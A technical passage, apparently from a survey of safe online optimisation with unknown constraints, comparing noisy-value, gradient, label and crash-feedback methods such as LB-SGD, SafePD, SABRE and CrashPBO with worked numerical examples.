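For the curved example with T = 100, b = 1 and r = 0.5, the theorem gives η ≈ 0.11, α ≈ 0.021 and h ≈ 0.0011. The learner climbs to about 0.975 and stays there, because step 4 pulls it back in every round. Its regret is about 7.4, whereas ROGD with the same step size would have a regret of about 5.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from α. The lemmas behind the theorem allow a smaller α with a smaller h, which would remove most of the difference.

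The choice of α also makes Hutchinson and Alizadeh's experiments on two-dimensional problems harder to interpret. In one set of runs, MP-ROGD has clearly higher average regret than a learner that also estimates its loss gradients from values but knows the constraint. They suggest that safety adds more regret when the learner has less information about the constraint. But their printed formula sets α to 1.8/√T, twice what the theorem gives for their step size, so in a 100-round game MP-ROGD shrinks its action by 18% in every round. The learner that knows the constraint shrinks its set of actions by at most 10%. ROGD also outperforms MP-ROGD, but it takes steps twice as long. The experiments show that MP-ROGD performs worse with these settings, but not how much of the gap is due to the missing information.

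### Why noise changes the picture

With exact values, the learner can make h as small as it likes. Now suppose each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A forward difference contains two readings divided by h, so its standard deviation is √2·σ/h, which grows as the spacing shrinks. For smoothness 2 and σ = 0.01:

| Spacing h | Largest bias | Standard deviation | Pairs of readings needed to bring the standard deviation down to the largest bias |
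|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 20,000 |

The best spacing for a single pair of measurements is about 0.12, which still gives a typical error of about 0.17. At the 0.0011 spacing that MP-ROGD used above, the standard deviation of the estimated slope would be about 13, although the slopes in the safe set are never steeper than 2.

Averaging n readings reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. To make the error in the gradient estimate ten times smaller, the learner has to make the spacing ten times smaller, which multiplies the noise in the estimate by ten. Averaging then has to reduce the noise by an extra factor of 100, which takes 10,000 times as many readings. In general, the number of readings grows as σ²/h⁴. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) uses a rule of this form, which also gives about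 20,000 readings per point for h = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error.

A one-dimensional learner that uses 40,000 actions to estimate each gradient can take only 25 gradient steps in a game of a million actions. If it keeps the spacing at 0.1 instead, the bias remains, and so does the extra caution needed to guard against it. Linear constraints avoid this trade-off because a linear function has no curvature to cause bias, and the learner can combine all its readings into one estimate.

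Noise that is the same at every point measured in a round is less harmful. If a sensor reads 0.05 too high throughout a round, the error cancels in the forward difference. The error remains in the measured constraint value, so the learner must still allow for it before certifying an action.

### Noisy values and noisy gradients in one algorithm

Usmanova analyses one algorithm, LB-SGD, with both kinds of noisy signal, which makes it possible to see what gradients are worth. The algorithm minimises a single fixed objective f, and it keeps away from the boundary by adding a logarithmic barrier. For one constraint, it takes gradient steps on

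B(x) = f(x) − τ·log(−g(x)), with gradient ∇f(x) + τ·∇g(x)/s, where s = −g(x).

The barrier grows without limit as the slack s goes to zero, so the steps turn away from the boundary. A smaller τ lets the learner get closer to the true optimum. In the curved example with f(x) = −x, the minimum of B is at 0.905 for τ = 0.1 and at 0.990 for τ = 0.01.

The barrier alone doesn't guarantee safety, since a long step could cross the boundary. LB-SGD therefore limits each step so that the slack falls by at most half. At 0.5 in the curved example, with L = 4, the longest permitted step is about 0.2. When the readings are noisy, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound on the slack, and all the points it measures are safe with high probability.

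Noise in the constraint value is the main difficulty, because the algorithm divides by the slack. Near 0.990, with τ = 0.01, the slack is about 0.02. An error of 0.0002 in the slack changes the barrier's gradient by about 0.01, which is as large as the learner's target accuracy. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, getting the standard error down to 0.0002 takes 2,500 readings at that action. For τ = 0.001, the standard error must be smaller still, which takes 25 million readings.

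The number of readings per step thus grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the target accuracy. Gradient noise matters less because the barrier multiplies it by τ/s, which stays bounded, so 1/ε² readings would be enough for the gradient alone. A learner without gradients estimates them from differences between readings at points a distance of order ε apart, which takes about d²/ε⁴ readings. Since the constraint value already requires 1/ε⁴ readings, estimating the gradients increases the number only by a factor of d².

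The total is the number of steps multiplied by the readings per step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Steps | Total with noisy values and gradients | Total with noisy values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁷ | d²/ε⁷ |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | d²/ε⁶ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | d²/ε⁵ |

In the two convex cases, the learner ends with an action whose objective value is within ε of the best safe value. In the non-convex case, it is only guaranteed to find a point that nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, and that point may be a poor local solution. For a convex problem with ten coordinates and ε = 0.1, the learner needs on the order of a million measurements with gradients and a hundred million without.

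The constants can be much larger than these figures suggest. The proof guarantees a slack of at least cτ, where c falls exponentially with the number of constraints. Even under the most favourable assumption about the constraints' slopes, c is 1/24 for one constraint and 1/800 for two. The number of readings required grows as 1/c⁴, so adding a second constraint multiplies the bound by more than a million. This bound covers the worst case and doesn't predict how many readings a designer will need.

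The earlier paper by Usmanova and colleagues shows more directly how many extra measurements noise requires, because it analyses nearly the same method with exact and with noisy values. For a non-convex problem with one constraint, the number of measurements is of order d/ε³ with exact values and d³/ε⁷ with noisy values. The power of d is higher than in the table because the method measures along the coordinates. The biases of the d coordinates add up, so the spacing has to shrink by a factor of √d, which multiplies the number of readings needed at each point by d². LB-SGD measures in random directions, and its bound on the bias doesn't grow with d. It draws these directions from a sphere because Gaussian steps have no maximum length and might land on an unsafe action.

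Usmanova and colleagues also tested the noisy version in a simulation of a cutting machine, with two settings to tune and a limit on the roughness of the finished part. In all 20 runs, the method reached a local optimum and never exceeded the limit.

These totals count the measurements a learner needs to find a good action when the objective never changes. They are not regret bounds, because they ignore the losses along the way. If the objective is fixed and convex, a learner can run LB-SGD until it reaches accuracy ε and then play the result for the remaining rounds. With noisy gradients, the first stage adds regret of order 1/ε⁶ and the second adds regret of order εT. Choosing ε to balance the two gives total regret of order T^(6/7), or about 140,000 over a million rounds. This guarantee no longer holds if an adversary can change the loss.

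### Results from 2025 and 2026

Usmanova noted in 2022 that nobody had proved a lower bound for safe convex optimisation with noisy values of unknown constraints, so it was unclear whether the high powers of 1/ε were necessary. They are unnecessary when the learner observes noisy gradients and has a single smooth constraint. *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) replaces the barrier with the Lagrangian f(x) + λg(x), where λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for using up slack. Its gradient, ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x), involves no division by the slack, so noise is not amplified without limit near the boundary.

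However, most methods based on the Lagrangian visit unsafe points. In the curved example, the Lagrangian is −x + λ(x² − 1), and its minimum, at 1/(2λ), is safe exactly when λ ≥ 0.5. Usmanova and Levy's algorithm, SafePD, starts with a large λ and lowers it in steps small enough that λ never falls below this value. Each new minimum must also lie in a certifiably safe ball around the previous one. The learner might go from λ = 1 to 0.8 and then 0.7, with minima at 0.5, 0.625 and 0.71.

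| Problem, with noisy values and gradients | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |
| Convex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |

For a convex problem with one constraint and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of readings from the order of 10¹² to 10⁸. To handle several constraints, SafePD combines them into a smoothed maximum, which increases the number of readings by a factor of 1/ε and removes the advantage in the non-convex case. Usmanova and Levy point out that the algorithm's nested loops make it harder to extend to online problems.

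Changing the barrier can also stop noise from blowing up. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization based on Adaptive Relaxed Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces the logarithm with a quadratic function near the boundary and beyond it. The barrier then has a gradient at unsafe points too, so the algorithm can recover from a violation, but it no longer guarantees that every iterate is safe.

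*Anytime-Feasible Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization Under Gradient Uncertainty* (2026) gives a method that keeps every iterate safe with noisy gradients. The squared size of its step direction, averaged over K iterations, shrinks like 1/K. Because K counts iterations rather than readings, this rate can't be compared directly with the totals above.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines a log barrier with gradients estimated from differences between measurements. Both the policies it trains and the extra policies it measures stay safe with high probability, and the leading term of its sample complexity does not depend on the dimension d. LB-SGD's total number of measurements grows with d², but the new result covers only policies trained on human feedback, so it doesn't show that general constraints can avoid the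 d². In a test on a language model, the method stayed safe throughout training, while a primal-dual method that allowed violations during training produced a more helpful model.

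## Working from safe-or-unsafe labels

A safe-or-unsafe label gives a learner much less information than even a noisy constraint value. If labels are random and their probabilities depend on the constraint value, the learner can still estimate that value by collecting many labels. It can then be safe in every round with regret of order √T. Exact labels on certified actions give no information, so a learner that receives exact labels needs someone to judge actions it hasn't taken, or a task in which failure is acceptable.

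### What one random label is worth

Under the logistic model, the probability p of the label "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), or about 0.38 at the action 0.5 in the running example. A learner that plays 0.5 many times can estimate p from the share of "unsafe" labels, compute the constraint value as g = log(p/(1 − p)), and use that value to find a.

A small change in a changes p by p(1 − p)·x times as much. After n labels at the same action, the standard error of the estimate of a is therefore about

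1/(x·√(p(1 − p)·n)).

Suppose the probability p of a "safe" label is a logistic function of the constraint's value. Where that value is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.235, so estimating the value with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 42,600 labels. If the learner instead observes the value directly, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same precision takes 100 readings.

One label at 0.5 gives about as much information as one sensor reading with a noise of 2.06. The number of labels needed to match one reading therefore depends on the noise of the sensor they replace. It is 426 when the noise is 0.1, but would be four or five if the noise were 1.

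The table shows how this affects regret under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of exploration strategies. The learner updates its certified set in every round.

| Rounds | Regret with noisy values | Regret with labels | Regret of always playing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 13 | about 250 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 400 | about 8,100 | 500,000 |

Both learners' regret grows roughly like √T, but the learner with labels has about 20 times as much.

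Labels can also vary in accuracy. Suppose the probability of an "unsafe" label is 1/(1 + e^(−k·g(x))), where a larger k means that the labeller makes fewer mistakes. The next table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.02 if the learner knows k.

| k | Share of "unsafe" at 0.5 | Labels needed at 0.5 | Labels needed at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 42,600 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 5,700 | 440 |
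| 20 | 0.005% | 551,000 | 32 |

A more accurate labeller helps up to a point. With k = 20, labels near the boundary are very informative, but at 0.5 the learner almost always gets the same label and learns very little. As k grows further, the labels become exact, and labels for actions strictly inside the safe set become useless.

### From labels to certified actions

Sridharan and Yoo give one algorithm that handles both noisy values and random labels. It uses two subroutines, which they call oracles because the analysis uses only their guarantees. An online regression oracle estimates constraint values, and an online learning oracle chooses promising actions from the set the algorithm allows in each round.

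The analysis assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. The running example fits if the actions stop at 1, a lies between 0 and 2, and the loss is 1 − x, which leaves regret differences between actions unchanged. Each round has six steps:

1. Find the version space F_t, the set of constraint functions that are still plausible given the regression oracle's past predictions.
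2. Build the optimistic set O_t and the pessimistic set P_t from F_t.
3. Ask the online learning oracle for a probability distribution over O_t.
4. Use a mapping M to turn this into a distribution over P_t.
5. Draw an action from the new distribution and play it.
6. Pass the label or noisy value to the regression oracle, and the loss function to the online learning oracle.

The regression oracle is what allows labels into the algorithm. A label is 0 or 1, so it can't be compared directly with a constraint value of −0.5. The oracle instead produces a prediction ẑ_t of the constraint value at each action played. Its guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

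Σ (ẑ_t − g(x_t))² ≤ R,

where R grows much more slowly than T. The version space contains every function f whose values satisfy Σ (f(x_s) − ẑ_s)² ≤ R over the rounds so far. The true constraint satisfies this inequality whenever the oracle's guarantee holds, so with high probability it is never excluded.

For noisy values, ordinary least-squares methods for online prediction provide such an oracle. For labels, online logistic regression does. Its own guarantee concerns how well it predicts labels, and a lemma in Sridharan and Yoo converts this into a guarantee about constraint values:

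R = (4/λ)·R_label + ((16 + 24λ)/λ²)·log(4·log(T)/δ).

Here R_label is the logistic method's regret at predicting labels, and λ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns constraint values into label probabilities. Where the curve is flat, very different constraint values give almost the same label probabilities, so a learner can predict labels well and still estimate the value poorly. For the logistic curve between −1 and 1, λ is about 0.197.

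### The terms of the regret bound

With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action is safe and, for every κ > 0 and α > 0,

Regret ≤ Σ V_κ + κ·(αT + 20·R·E(α)/α) + R_OL + √(2T·log(1/δ)).

The first two terms are the regret added by replacing optimistic choices with safe ones. R_OL is the regret the online learning oracle would have if the learner could play its optimistic choices directly. The last term accounts for the chance that randomly drawn actions turn out worse than expected.

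To measure that price, Sridharan and Yoo use the width of an action, which is the largest difference between the constraint values that two functions in the version space give it. Playing a wide action is informative, because its signal helps to separate the remaining functions. For a given κ, V_κ is

(loss of the safe action − loss of the optimistic one) − κ·(width of the safe action),

averaged over the random draws, for the worst possible loss function and the best possible mapping into the pessimistic set. A positive V_κ means that the learner gives up loss without getting enough information in return.

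Suppose the version space in the running example has narrowed a to between 0.8 and 1.25. The optimistic choice is 1, but the learner can certify actions only up to 0.8. Under the example's loss function, playing 0.8 adds 0.2 to the loss compared with playing 1, and the width at 0.8 is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. With κ = 1, the extra loss minus κ times the width is 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16. If the learner played 0 instead, the extra loss would be 1 and the width would be zero, so the difference would be 1 for any κ.

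The second term bounds the total width the learner can encounter over the whole game, and it depends on the eluder dimension E(α). This dimension counts how many times a new action can surprise a learner that nearly knows the constraint at all its earlier actions. An action is ε-dependent on earlier ones if any two functions whose differences at the earlier actions have a root sum of squares of at most ε also differ by at most ε at the new action, and ε-independent otherwise. E(α) is the length of the longest list of actions in which each is ε-independent of those before it, with the same ε > α throughout.

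In the running example, two values of a that differ by D give constraint values that differ by D·x. A new action can therefore be independent of the earlier ones only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares. The longest list has ten actions for α = 0.1, starting just above 0.05 and reaching about 0.8, and 17 actions for α = 0.01. For linear constraints in d dimensions, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/α). For a finite class, it is at most the number of functions minus one.

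The proof uses this dimension to count the rounds in which the width exceeds ε. In each such round, two functions in the version space differ by more than ε at the new action. If that action is ε-dependent on K separate groups of earlier actions, the functions must also have differed on each group, by more than Kε² in total squared distance. But both functions are close to the oracle's predictions, so their total squared distance from each other is at most 4R, which means that K is at most 4R/ε². A counting argument shows that if there were many wide rounds, at least one action would depend on more groups than this. The number of wide rounds is therefore at most

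(4R/ε² + 1)·E(ε).

Summing over different values of ε gives αT + 20·R·E(α)/α. If we ignore the slow change in E(α), the best α makes this about 9·√(R·E·T). For linear constraints, R and E are both of order d up to logarithms, so this term is of order d√T.

Labels affect the bound mainly through R. With δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the logarithmic part of the conversion formula alone is about 3,400. Even if we ignore every other source of regret, the guaranteed regret doesn't fall below that of always playing 0.5 until about nine million rounds. The learner in the first table has much lower regret than always playing 0.5 within 1,000 rounds, so the nine million figure reflects the proof's conservative constants more than the difficulty of the problem.

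### When V_κ must be small

Some dependence on V_κ is also unavoidable. Sridharan and Yoo consider a problem with no contexts, a fixed loss function and a finite eluder dimension at every scale, in which each unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one. They show that if, for some κ, the average of V_κ stays above a positive constant as T grows, no algorithm that is safe in every round with high probability can have regret sublinear in T.

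The proof considers a learner that keeps playing the widest action it can certify. Because the total width is limited, the widths in the pessimistic set eventually shrink towards zero. The learner then has almost nothing left to learn from actions in that set, so a positive V_κ can come only from a gap in loss. The lower bound of c*T from the discussion of the two-constraint test then applies, with this gap as c*.

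Sridharan and Yoo prove this for values with Gaussian noise. The final step of their proof also covers random labels, because a learner that knew the exact constraint values could generate the labels itself by drawing them with the right probabilities. So if exact values are not enough to certify a new action, labels are not enough either. However, the result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a lower bound on regret for a game of a given length.

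### Linear and generalised linear constraints

For a linear constraint a·x ≤ b, the mapping scales each optimistic choice back until it is certified, as OSOCO does. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance and every action has length at most D_a, the same scaling argument shows that V_κ is at most zero when κ = G·D_a/b, which is 1 in the running example. The first term of the bound then disappears, and with linear losses the regret is of order (d/b)·√T up to logarithmic factors.

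The online learning oracle still has to choose from an optimistic set that usually isn't convex. Sridharan and Yoo run gradient descent on its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 optimistic actions, so the oracle picks one of these at random, using the weights as probabilities. For example, if the constraint could be 2x₁ ≤ 1 or 2x₂ ≤ 1 and gradient descent reaches (1, 1), the oracle can pick (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. With linear losses, this random choice has the same expected loss as (1, 1). The learner then scales the chosen action back to (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5).

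The result extends to generalised linear constraints σ(a·x − b) ≤ 0, where σ is a known increasing function with σ(0) = 0. Applying σ doesn't change which constraint values are positive, so the optimistic and pessimistic sets stay the same. It can shrink the widths, but if the slope of σ is at least c, the required κ grows by at most a factor of 1/c.

This gives a second way to use logistic labels. If the learner counts "unsafe" as +½ and "safe" as −½, the average label at x is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))) − ½, which is positive exactly when g(x) is positive. The label is a noisy value of a generalised linear constraint with c ≈ 0.197, so the learner can use least squares instead of logistic regression, and κ grows by a factor of about five.

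If no good mapping is known, the designer can search for the best one in each round by solving a minimax problem, but this requires a value for κ. Sridharan and Yoo suggest starting with κ = √T and halving it while V_κ stays negative. Solving the minimax problem can take a lot of computation, and for general loss functions they prove only that a suitable online learning oracle exists and do not give an efficient one.

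### A signal that names one of several constraints

Sridharan and Yoo also propose logistic regression for the signal in which a person names one constraint, choosing constraint i with probability proportional to e^(f_i). This signal failed the two-constraint test because the choice probabilities stay the same when all the values f_i rise by the same amount.

The failure also appears in the conversion from label predictions to constraint values. For several constraints, the lemma requires the function log Σ e^(f_i) to be strongly convex. But if all the f_i rise by 1, this function also rises by 1, so it has no curvature in that direction. The regression oracle can therefore learn the differences between the constraints but not their common level, which safety depends on. The 2025 version of the paper uses absolute values |f_i| in the exponents, for quantities whose size must not exceed a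 limit. It has the same problem, because raising all the |f_i| by the same amount leaves the label predictions unchanged.

Letting the person answer "none", with a fixed weight of 1, restores the missing curvature. For two constraints with values between −1 and 1, λ is then about 0.06, roughly a third of its value for a single safe-or-unsafe label. The lemma then applies, but the part of R that grows like 1/λ² becomes about ten times as large.

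### When a certified action is reported unsafe

Under the logistic model with k = 1, the learner in the running example gets the label "unsafe" 38% of the time when it plays 0.5. It gets this label 27% of the time even when it plays 0, which is safe under every possible constraint. The meaning of an "unsafe" label depends on what the label records.

In some applications the label is a judgment that can be wrong. For example, an inspector may call a safe machine setting dangerous. A single "unsafe" label is then weak evidence, so the learner should include it in the regression and keep the action if it is still in the updated pessimistic set. Castellano and colleagues' rule of dropping an action the first time it causes damage would be wrong here, because it would eliminate action 0.5 after fewer than three plays on average.

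In other applications the label records actual harm, such as a side effect of a drug. The condition g(x) ≤ 0 then means only that the probability of harm is at most 50%, so an algorithm can satisfy its guarantee in every round while harming more than a third of the patients. A designer who wants a harm rate of at most 5% has to require g(x) ≤ log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94 and use g(x) + 2.94 as the constraint value.

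The stricter limit also makes learning slower, because harm becomes rare. At a 5% harm rate, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so a label carries about a fifth as much information about g as it does at 50%. At 1%, it carries about a twenty-fifth as much. The proof's constants worsen by more than this. If the range of g has to extend down to −4, λ falls from 0.197 to 0.018, and the part of R that grows like 1/λ² becomes more than 100 times as large.

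The label model also has to be right. Suppose the labeller in the running example is more reliable than the learner assumes, with a true k of 2 instead of 1. At 0.5, about 27% of the labels are "unsafe", so the learner concludes that the constraint value there is −1. That would mean that a = 0 and every action is safe. With enough labels, the learner becomes confident in this conclusion and plays an unsafe action.

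Labels collected at the action 0 help to prevent this error. They carry no information about a, but the constraint value there is known to be −1, so the learner can estimate k from them. The share of "unsafe" labels is 27% if k is 1 and 12% if k is 2. A designer should collect enough labels at an action with a known constraint value to check the model before using it to certify other actions as safe.

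### SABRE: exact labels from an outside labeller

Bennett and colleagues' algorithm SABRE (Safe Binary-feedback Reinforcement Learning) uses exact labels in reinforcement learning, where each action can affect the situations, or states, that the agent meets next. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, with A actions available in each state, and queries a labeller between episodes.

In a simple version, each episode has one step. The environment proposes a setting between 0 and 2, and the agent either applies it or declines. Declining is always safe, and applying a setting is safe up to an unknown cut-off at 1. If the agent knows that 0.9 is safe and 1.2 is unsafe, it can tell whether any proposal outside the interval from 0.9 to 1.2 is safe. This interval is the region of disagreement, because a proposal inside it is safe under some cut-offs that fit the labels and unsafe under others. The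 agent declines any proposal in this region and asks afterwards whether it would have been safe.

If the proposals are uniformly random and the agent starts with no knowledge of the cut-off, it asks an average of about 14 questions in 1,000 episodes and about 27 in a million. Each answer shrinks the region where the agent is unsure, so most new proposals fall outside it and the agent doesn't need to ask. But an adversary who knew what the agent had asked could always propose a setting inside the region, and the agent would have to keep asking.

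This is why the eluder dimension is no help with exact labels. If constraint functions take only the values −1 and +1 and the cut-off may lie anywhere, a new action can always fall between two cut-offs that agree on all earlier actions. The eluder dimension is then infinite at small scales. Bennett and colleagues use two measures of complexity that can be finite in this case:

- The VC dimension, d_VC, is the largest number of points that the possible safety functions can label in every combination. For a single cut-off it is 1.
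- The disagreement coefficient, d_θ, limits how large the region of disagreement can be compared with the error of the remaining functions. For a cut-off inside the range of uniform proposals it is 2.

In problems with several steps, the agent's own behaviour determines which states it visits. Bennett and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to visit the states it needs to learn about if it simply pursues its reward, switches to a known safe policy whenever it reaches the region of disagreement, and asks for labels there. Its policy may also change in every episode, so the usual bounds on the number of label requests don't apply, because they assume that states come from a fixed distribution.

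### The two loops of SABRE

SABRE makes uncertainty itself the goal of exploration. It uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that can optimise any reward while using only policies from a permitted set. The outer loop runs H times, once for each step of an episode:

1. List the policies that are safe under every safety function consistent with the labels, together with the known safe policy. Keep this list fixed until the next pass.
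2. In the inner loop, give the agent a reward for visiting the region of disagreement and find the listed policy that earns the most.
3. Run this policy for a batch of episodes. Ask the labeller about each state and action whose safety is still uncertain, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the smaller region.

When the outer loop ends, the agent optimises the real reward over all the policies it can now certify.

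The outer loop lets the agent reach new places. For example, a robot may have to learn that it can safely cross one room before it can see the next and ask about it. After h passes of the outer loop, the agent can judge almost everything a safe policy might meet in its first h steps. In the inner loop, each batch at least halves the chance that the chosen policy enters the region of disagreement, until this chance is negligible.

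During training, SABRE is safe with certainty, not only with high probability, because each policy it runs is safe under every safety function not yet ruled out, and the true function is always among them. This requires a correctly specified class of safety functions, a known safe policy and a labeller who never makes a mistake. If the labeller in the one-step example calls 1.1 safe, the agent discards the true cut-off at 1. It then treats all smaller settings as safe, so it never requests the labels that could correct the mistake.

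The main theorem also needs d_Π, the policy-cover dimension, which is the number of policies needed to cover the states that any other safe policy visits. In a problem with S states it is at most S. With probability at least 1 − δ, SABRE returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Up to logarithms, the number of episodes is at most of order

H⁴·d_Π·d_θ²·d_VC/ε + H·d_Π·n(ε/H²),

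where n(ε/H²) is the number of episodes the underlying algorithm needs for accuracy ε/H². With a further failure probability of at most δ, the number of labels is at most of order

A·H²·d_Π·d_θ²·d_VC·log(1/ε).

SABRE mainly reduces the number of labels, which can save a labeller a great deal of time but doesn't save the agent any. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the bound on labels, while the first term of the bound on episodes becomes ten times as large. With a finite set of states and a standard algorithm called UCB-VI, the total number of episodes grows like H⁸·S⁴·A/ε², so the same reduction in ε makes it 100 times as large.

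These bounds cover sample complexity (how long the agent trains before it finds a good policy) but not regret (how much reward it misses along the way). If the reward function is fixed, an agent could train for about 1/ε² episodes and then use the final policy, which would give regret of order T^(2/3) over T episodes for fixed H and S. This conversion doesn't work if an adversary can change the reward in every episode.

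Bennett and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can stay safe during training while earning low rewards. They built a task with one path that earns high rewards but teaches the agent little about safety, and another that earns low rewards but teaches it about safety quickly. SABRE first took the low-reward path and received negative rewards. After 7,000 episodes it had a near-optimal policy, had taken no unsafe actions in any of five runs, and had asked for labels on only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. The underlying learning algorithm, PPO, lacks the efficiency guarantee that the theorem assumes, so the experiment supports the safety argument more directly than it supports the bounds.

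### Crash constraints

Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether an action will fail, but a failure is only a nuisance. A robot that falls over while learning to jump may have to be picked up and restarted. Engineers often tune such robots with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to a small number of trials and uses it to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes crash constraints from safe and constrained optimisation. Safe optimisation tries to satisfy the constraint in every trial, while constrained optimisation requires this only of the final choice. With crash constraints, the learner gets no measurement from a failed trial and learns only that the trial failed.

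*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) combines safe-or-unsafe labels with the measurements from successful trials. In its model, the robot succeeds when a quantity q(x) is at most an unknown limit c. A success gives a noisy reading of q(x) and shows that q(x) ≤ c. A failure shows only that q(x) ≥ c, and the model treats all values above c as equally compatible with the failure.

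A Gaussian process models q, giving a predicted value and an uncertainty for every action. The mixed model uses both the failures and the readings that show how close each success came to the limit. A standard regression model cannot use the failures, because they have no measured value, and a standard classifier ignores the readings. The mixed model also estimates c from the data along with its other parameters.

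In a version of the running example, the learner can measure a load q(x) = a·x only when the trial succeeds. It reads loads near 0.5 and 0.8 at the actions 0.5 and 0.8, and crashes at 1.3. If the load is linear, c must lie between about 0.8 and 1.3. A classifier would put the boundary in the same range. But if a second control also adds to the load, the estimate of c applies to that control too, whereas a classifier has to learn a separate boundary for it.

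A learner that never crashed could not find c, because the readings from successful trials fail the two-constraint test. Crashes supply the missing information.

Marco and colleagues' algorithm chooses the trial with the highest value of

(expected improvement on the best result so far) × (probability of success).

A trial with an expected improvement of 0.2 and a 90% chance of success scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. One with an expected improvement of 0.6 and a 40% chance scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the algorithm chooses the second trial even though it will probably end in a crash. The rule does not limit the total number of crashes. At the end, the algorithm recommends only an action whose estimated probability of success is at least 1 − δ, but this estimate is only as reliable as the model. On a real four-legged robot, the method found significantly higher jumps than manual tuning.

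*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) studies a learner that receives no numerical values for the reward or the constraint. A user compares two trials and says which was better, and can also report a crash. The method, CrashPBO, records each crashed trial as worse than every successful one, so 15 successes and 5 crashes add 75 comparisons to the data. These comparisons steer the model away from settings near the crashes.

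In simulations where about half of all settings crashed, this reduced the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11% (the 63% reduction that Menn and colleagues report) when the user compared each new trial with the best one so far. When the user compared two new trials each time, the share fell only from 18% to 12%. Performance improved slightly in both cases.

The experiments also included SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to avoid unsafe trials with high probability. When its model was correct, SafeOpt had few crashes but performed no better than random search. On standard test functions that didn't match its model, its formal guarantee gave no advantage, and it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO even though it received numerical measurements that CrashPBO didn't have.

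The tests on real hardware are small. In 20 trials of swinging a pendulum upright, CrashPBO failed 4 times, the same method without crash reports failed 8 times and random search failed 9 times. With a weight attached, they failed 6, 8 and 12 times, respectively. The difference between 6 and 8 failures in 20 trials could easily be chance. Avoiding crashes also saves time. In the quadcopter tests, the median trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 without.

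Menn and colleagues state that CrashPBO does not guarantee safety, and they define a crash as something the system can recover from. Their model treats each setting as either always crashing or never crashing. In the pendulum test, however, one starting setting failed in the run with CrashPBO and succeeded in the run without crash reports. When the same setting can produce either label, a single crash is weaker evidence than the model implies, and the learner may avoid a good setting because of one unlucky trial.

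## Handling noisy values when the margin is missing or the constraint changes

The safe algorithms for noisy values rely on a fixed constraint and a starting action with a known safety margin. Aggarwal works out what a learner can achieve when one of these conditions fails. In his setting, the constraint g_t may change in every round. After each action, the learner receives the constraint's value and the gradients of the loss and the constraint, all with zero-mean errors of bounded variance. He measures regret against the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round, and assumes that at least one such action exists.

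His paper is a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Readers can check the short core arguments for the lower bounds on regret and violation below. The analysis of his algorithm, LEDGER, is longer and deserves more caution.

### Terminal, budget and hard violation

Write v_t for the constraint value g_t(x_t) of the action played in round t. Besides hard violation, Aggarwal uses two measures in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones:

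- Terminal violation is the final total, max(0, Σ v_t).
- Budget violation is the largest total over any interval of consecutive rounds, or zero if every such total is negative.

Terminal violation never exceeds budget violation, which never exceeds hard violation. The gaps can be large, as these sequences of 1,000 rounds show:

| Constraint values | Terminal | Budget | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1, … | 0 | 1 | 500 |
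| −1 for 500 rounds, then +1 for 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Budget violation has a physical meaning. Suppose a battery starts full, covers every overspend and recharges from every underspend, but can't charge beyond its capacity. Its shortfall after round t is

Γ_t = max(Γ_{t−1} + v_t, 0), starting from Γ_0 = 0,

and the largest shortfall over the game equals the budget violation. The alternating sequence therefore needs a battery of capacity 1. The sequence in the second row needs a capacity of 500, because the battery is already full during the first 500 rounds and can't store the surplus.

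Budget violation doesn't suit a drug dose or a robot near a person, where nothing can repay an unsafe round.

### A moving limit can look like a noisy sensor

Take actions between 0 and 1, a loss of −x and a constraint whose slope the learner knows to be 1. Consider two cases:

- **Noisy sensor.** The constraint value is always x − 0.5, and the sensor adds +θ or −θ with equal probability.
- **Moving limit.** The constraint value is x − 0.5 + θ or x − 0.5 − θ with equal probability in each round, and the sensor is exact.

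In both cases the learner observes x − 0.5 plus or minus θ, with the sign set by a fresh coin toss each round. The pair fails the two-constraint test at every action, including the unsafe ones, so no amount of data can tell the two cases apart. But the best action that is safe in every round is 0.5 with the noisy sensor, while with the moving limit it is almost certainly 0.5 − θ in a long game.

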